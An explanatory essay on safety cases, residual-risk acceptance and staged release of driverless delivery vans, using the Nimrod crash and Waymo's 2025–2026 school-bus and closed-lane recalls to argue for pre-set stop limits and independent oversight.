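In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that its writers had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. They had also left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

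One bad safety case does not prove that good ones are useless, but it suggests a check for the van company. The person who decides on release should read the open entries first, and the company should hire an outside team to find defeaters that its own engineers missed. If that team finds serious ones within a week, the company's list was too short.

### Who accepts the residual risk

Engineers can estimate the residual risk, but accepting it is a different kind of decision. Burton and Herd note that stakeholders may define acceptable residual risk differently, which can leave ethical questions about the system's behaviour unresolved. The van company earns money from each delivery, while people in the street bear most of the danger. Unlike a robotaxi, the van has no passengers who chose to ride in it.

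In a sensible arrangement, the engineers write the safety case, an assessor who does not report to them reviews it, and one named executive decides whether to sign the release. The public authority then decides whether the evidence is strong enough to allow the system on its streets. The executive should sign for a specific software version in specific conditions, with an expiry date, because the evidence does not automatically apply to the next version.

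California divides the decision to release an autonomous vehicle into stages. Manufacturers test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply for a deployment permit. Rules the state adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). At one point, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver and six had permits to test without one, according to the California State Assembly.

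Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. At an average of 15 mph, 50,000 miles take about 3,300 hours, and the full van fleet would drive that far in less than two days. Driving that distance without an injury would rule out only injury rates above about nine per 10,000 hours. The authority also has to examine what happened during those miles and how the company responded. Sierra Daily News reported that the new rules add safety readiness criteria and broader data reporting.

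Limits on use can make a residual risk acceptable before engineers have a full remedy. When Waymo recalled its software because of flooded roads, it first tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. All affected vehicles had these interim changes by 20 April 2026, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### What staged release buys

In a staged release, the company begins with a few vans and adds more only if they do well. Suppose it plans to run 10 vans for 30 days, then 50, then all 200. The table gives the expected numbers for each stage, using the highest injury rate consistent with the test log (3 per 10,000 hours) and the Good–Turing estimates of how often a van meets something new.

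| Vans | Hours in 30 days | Injuries at the worst rate | New types of encounter | New hazardous types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.9 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 4.5 | 150 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 60,000 | 18 | 600 | 30 |

If the vans are dangerous, starting with only 10 of them prevents most of the injuries in the first month. But the company also learns little from such a small stage. Even at the worst rate, the 10 vans would have a 41 percent chance of finishing the month without injuring anyone. The company should therefore base its decision about expanding on near-collisions and hazardous surprises, which are more frequent than injuries.

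The case for staged release is that some hazards will appear only on real streets. A test track contains only what its designers put there, and a safety driver may step in before anyone learns what the van would have done. Waiting for proof of safety could take decades, and human drivers would continue to hurt people in the meantime.

Suppose human-driven vans injure somebody once in 50,000 hours, and driverless vans either injure people half as often or do so at the worst rate in the table. Starting with 10 driverless vans instead of 200 leads to about 0.6 more injuries in the first month if they are safer, and prevents about 16 if they are that dangerous. The small start is better unless the company is about 97 percent sure that its vans are not that dangerous. The real possibilities are more varied, but starting with too many vans can clearly do more harm than starting with too few.

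The strongest objection to a staged release is that it experiments on people who have not agreed to take part. The residents of the first district bear a risk so that other districts can have safer vans later, and a company might choose a district where few people are likely to complain. A smaller fleet exposes fewer people but does not lower the risk from each passing van. The company can partly answer the objection by starting at low speeds, publishing its limits beforehand and letting the city stop the trial. It should also have to show that it could not have learned the same things on a test track.

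Starting in the easiest conditions is safest, but it provides little evidence about harder ones. A successful month of daytime driving on quiet streets does not justify night deliveries in the city centre. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes Waymo expanding in steps, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Waymo still found serious problems on freeways after putting cars into service there.

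### Logging surprises

After release, the company should treat every surprise as evidence about its hazard analysis, even if nobody was in danger. The log entry should record the software version, the conditions, what the van did and what a careful driver would have done. The analysts then classify the surprise by which of the three difficulties it exposed.

If the circumstance was not on the hazard list, the analysts add it and look for similar ones. After meeting a man with a mirror, they might add glass panels and polished lorries. If the circumstance was listed but the van responded unexpectedly, the engineers need to find the cause and test variations. If the van responded correctly but the circumstance was more common than expected, the analysts correct its frequency and recalculate the risk. In each case, they also check which claims in the safety case relied on the old belief.

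In testing, a van met a new type of unusual encounter about every 100 hours. At that rate, the fleet would meet 600 new types in its first 60,000 hours. The actual number should be lower, because each new type that the analysts add leaves fewer to discover. A count above 600 therefore suggests that the test driving did not represent the domain.

The company should not overreact to a count of 620, since the original estimate was uncertain. If new types made up 33 percent of unusual encounters instead of 25 percent, a constant rate would give a count of about 800. If the count is higher than that, the most likely explanation is a poor match between the test driving and the delivery routes, and the analysts should check where and when the extra types occur. If most come from one district or one time of night, the vans can avoid it while the rest of the service continues.

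A low count can be misleading because driverless vans have no test driver to notice odd events. The company could have staff watch a random 1 percent of the recordings, or 600 of the first 60,000 hours. At the rate seen in testing, they should find about 24 unusual encounters. If the automatic log contains only 12 of those, it is missing about half of all unusual encounters.

### Limits that stop the vans

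The company should write down before release which events will stop its vans. Afterwards, managers will have customers waiting and engineers who are confident that the latest event was a one-off. The limits might include these:

| Event | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Injury that the van may have contributed to | 1 | Keep the whole fleet out of similar situations until engineers find the cause |
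| Hazardous behaviour that returns after a fix | 1 | Treat the fix as failed and withdraw from those conditions |
| New hazardous types | 14 in a week | Halve the fleet and review the safety case |
| Wait for remote help | 2 minutes | Stop sending out vans |

The limit for new hazardous types is based on the company's expectation of about one a day, or seven a week. If they occur independently at that rate, 14 or more will appear by chance in only about 1.3 percent of weeks, so the limit would stop the vans needlessly about once every year and a half. If the true rate is twice as high, the limit would stop the vans in slightly more than half of all weeks, and the company would probably discover the problem within two weeks. A lower limit would reveal it sooner but cause more false alarms.

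The limit on waiting times is for events like the San Francisco blackout, in which the whole fleet needs help at once. Somebody outside the delivery business should have the authority to stop the vans. The company also needs to decide in advance what evidence it will require before restarting them, or it will restart them when the pressure becomes too great.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 show that a system can respond unexpectedly to a familiar circumstance. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, so any hazard list for an American city would include this situation. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too soon.

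The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up public buses and school buses, and this had not caused the problem until a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and move the car to clear the road.

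| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus with its stop arm out |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to deploy a fix |
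| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event within days of the wide release, even though the police had issued no citation for it, but the repair wasn't finished until 56 days after the event. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so they covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. NHTSA had opened its investigation because of a single incident, but it reasoned from the fleet's mileage that there had very likely been others.

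NHTSA records 12 citations related to Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, but it records no limit on where or when the cars could drive while engineers worked on the fix. A rule written in advance could have kept the cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes a request for nearly the same restriction.

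The problem recurred after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was loading children and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did no better on that occasion. But the incident shows that Waymo had fixed one cause of the hazard but not another. Analysts who started from the harm would have asked what keeps the car stopped if the remote worker is wrong.

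In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix ineffective, and the periods before and after the fix differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards includes at least six months of school. If Waymo's cars met school buses equally often in each month, most incidents would still have come after a fix that prevented 60 percent of them, but not after one that prevented nearly all.

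Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging but limited evidence, since the first known event in 2025 did not lead to a citation. A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with a loading school bus, before and after each software change.

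### Waymo and the closed lanes

Roadworks are equally predictable. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to help its cars better identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. These details come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the recall of 3,871 vehicles.

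The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second fault is harder to detect in a perception test, because a car can identify every cone correctly and still drive between them. Waymo changed how its software recognises construction zones and how it prioritises hazards, and made its cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

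*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing the repeated entries into construction zones and a car that had apparently tried to get around a police traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the California halt as the state's second that year.

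On 19 November Waymo filed two further recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo is still working on a remedy and is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had already finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

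Any hazard list should include "officer directing traffic", but a team that wrote only those words could have passed a test with an officer in plain view. The team also needed to consider what the car should remember when it loses sight of the officer. As with the towed pickup, the problem is how specifically the hazard is described, but an officer disappearing behind a passing lorry is not rare.

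In all these recalls, Waymo knew the circumstance could arise but did not know how its vehicles would respond. It needed to test these familiar circumstances in more variations, and to repeat those tests whenever a change to one part of the software could affect another. A better search for strange objects would have helped little.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo responds to criticism of these events by citing its overall record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that its cars had "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to Axios. Waymo also reports no collisions from the school-bus behaviour that led to a recall or from the closed-lane events behind the November recall.

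The overall record is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they have driven most, but much weaker evidence about their safety in rare situations on those roads. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. If each had a 1 percent chance of injuring a child, which parents would consider far too high, there would still be an 83 percent chance that none of the 19 caused an injury. Similarly, after 11 entries into closed lanes without a collision, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 24 percent of such entries end in a collision.

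The record therefore justifies keeping the cars on ordinary streets while Waymo corrects a specific weakness, but not in the conditions that expose it. This is roughly what happened on the freeways, though only after a second series of incidents.

California will lift its restriction when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The most direct way to do this would be to count encounters with closed lanes. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. But the restriction covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo cannot gather this evidence on California's freeways. It will have to begin with tests in simulation, on closed courses and in other states, and then argue that the results apply to roadworks in California.
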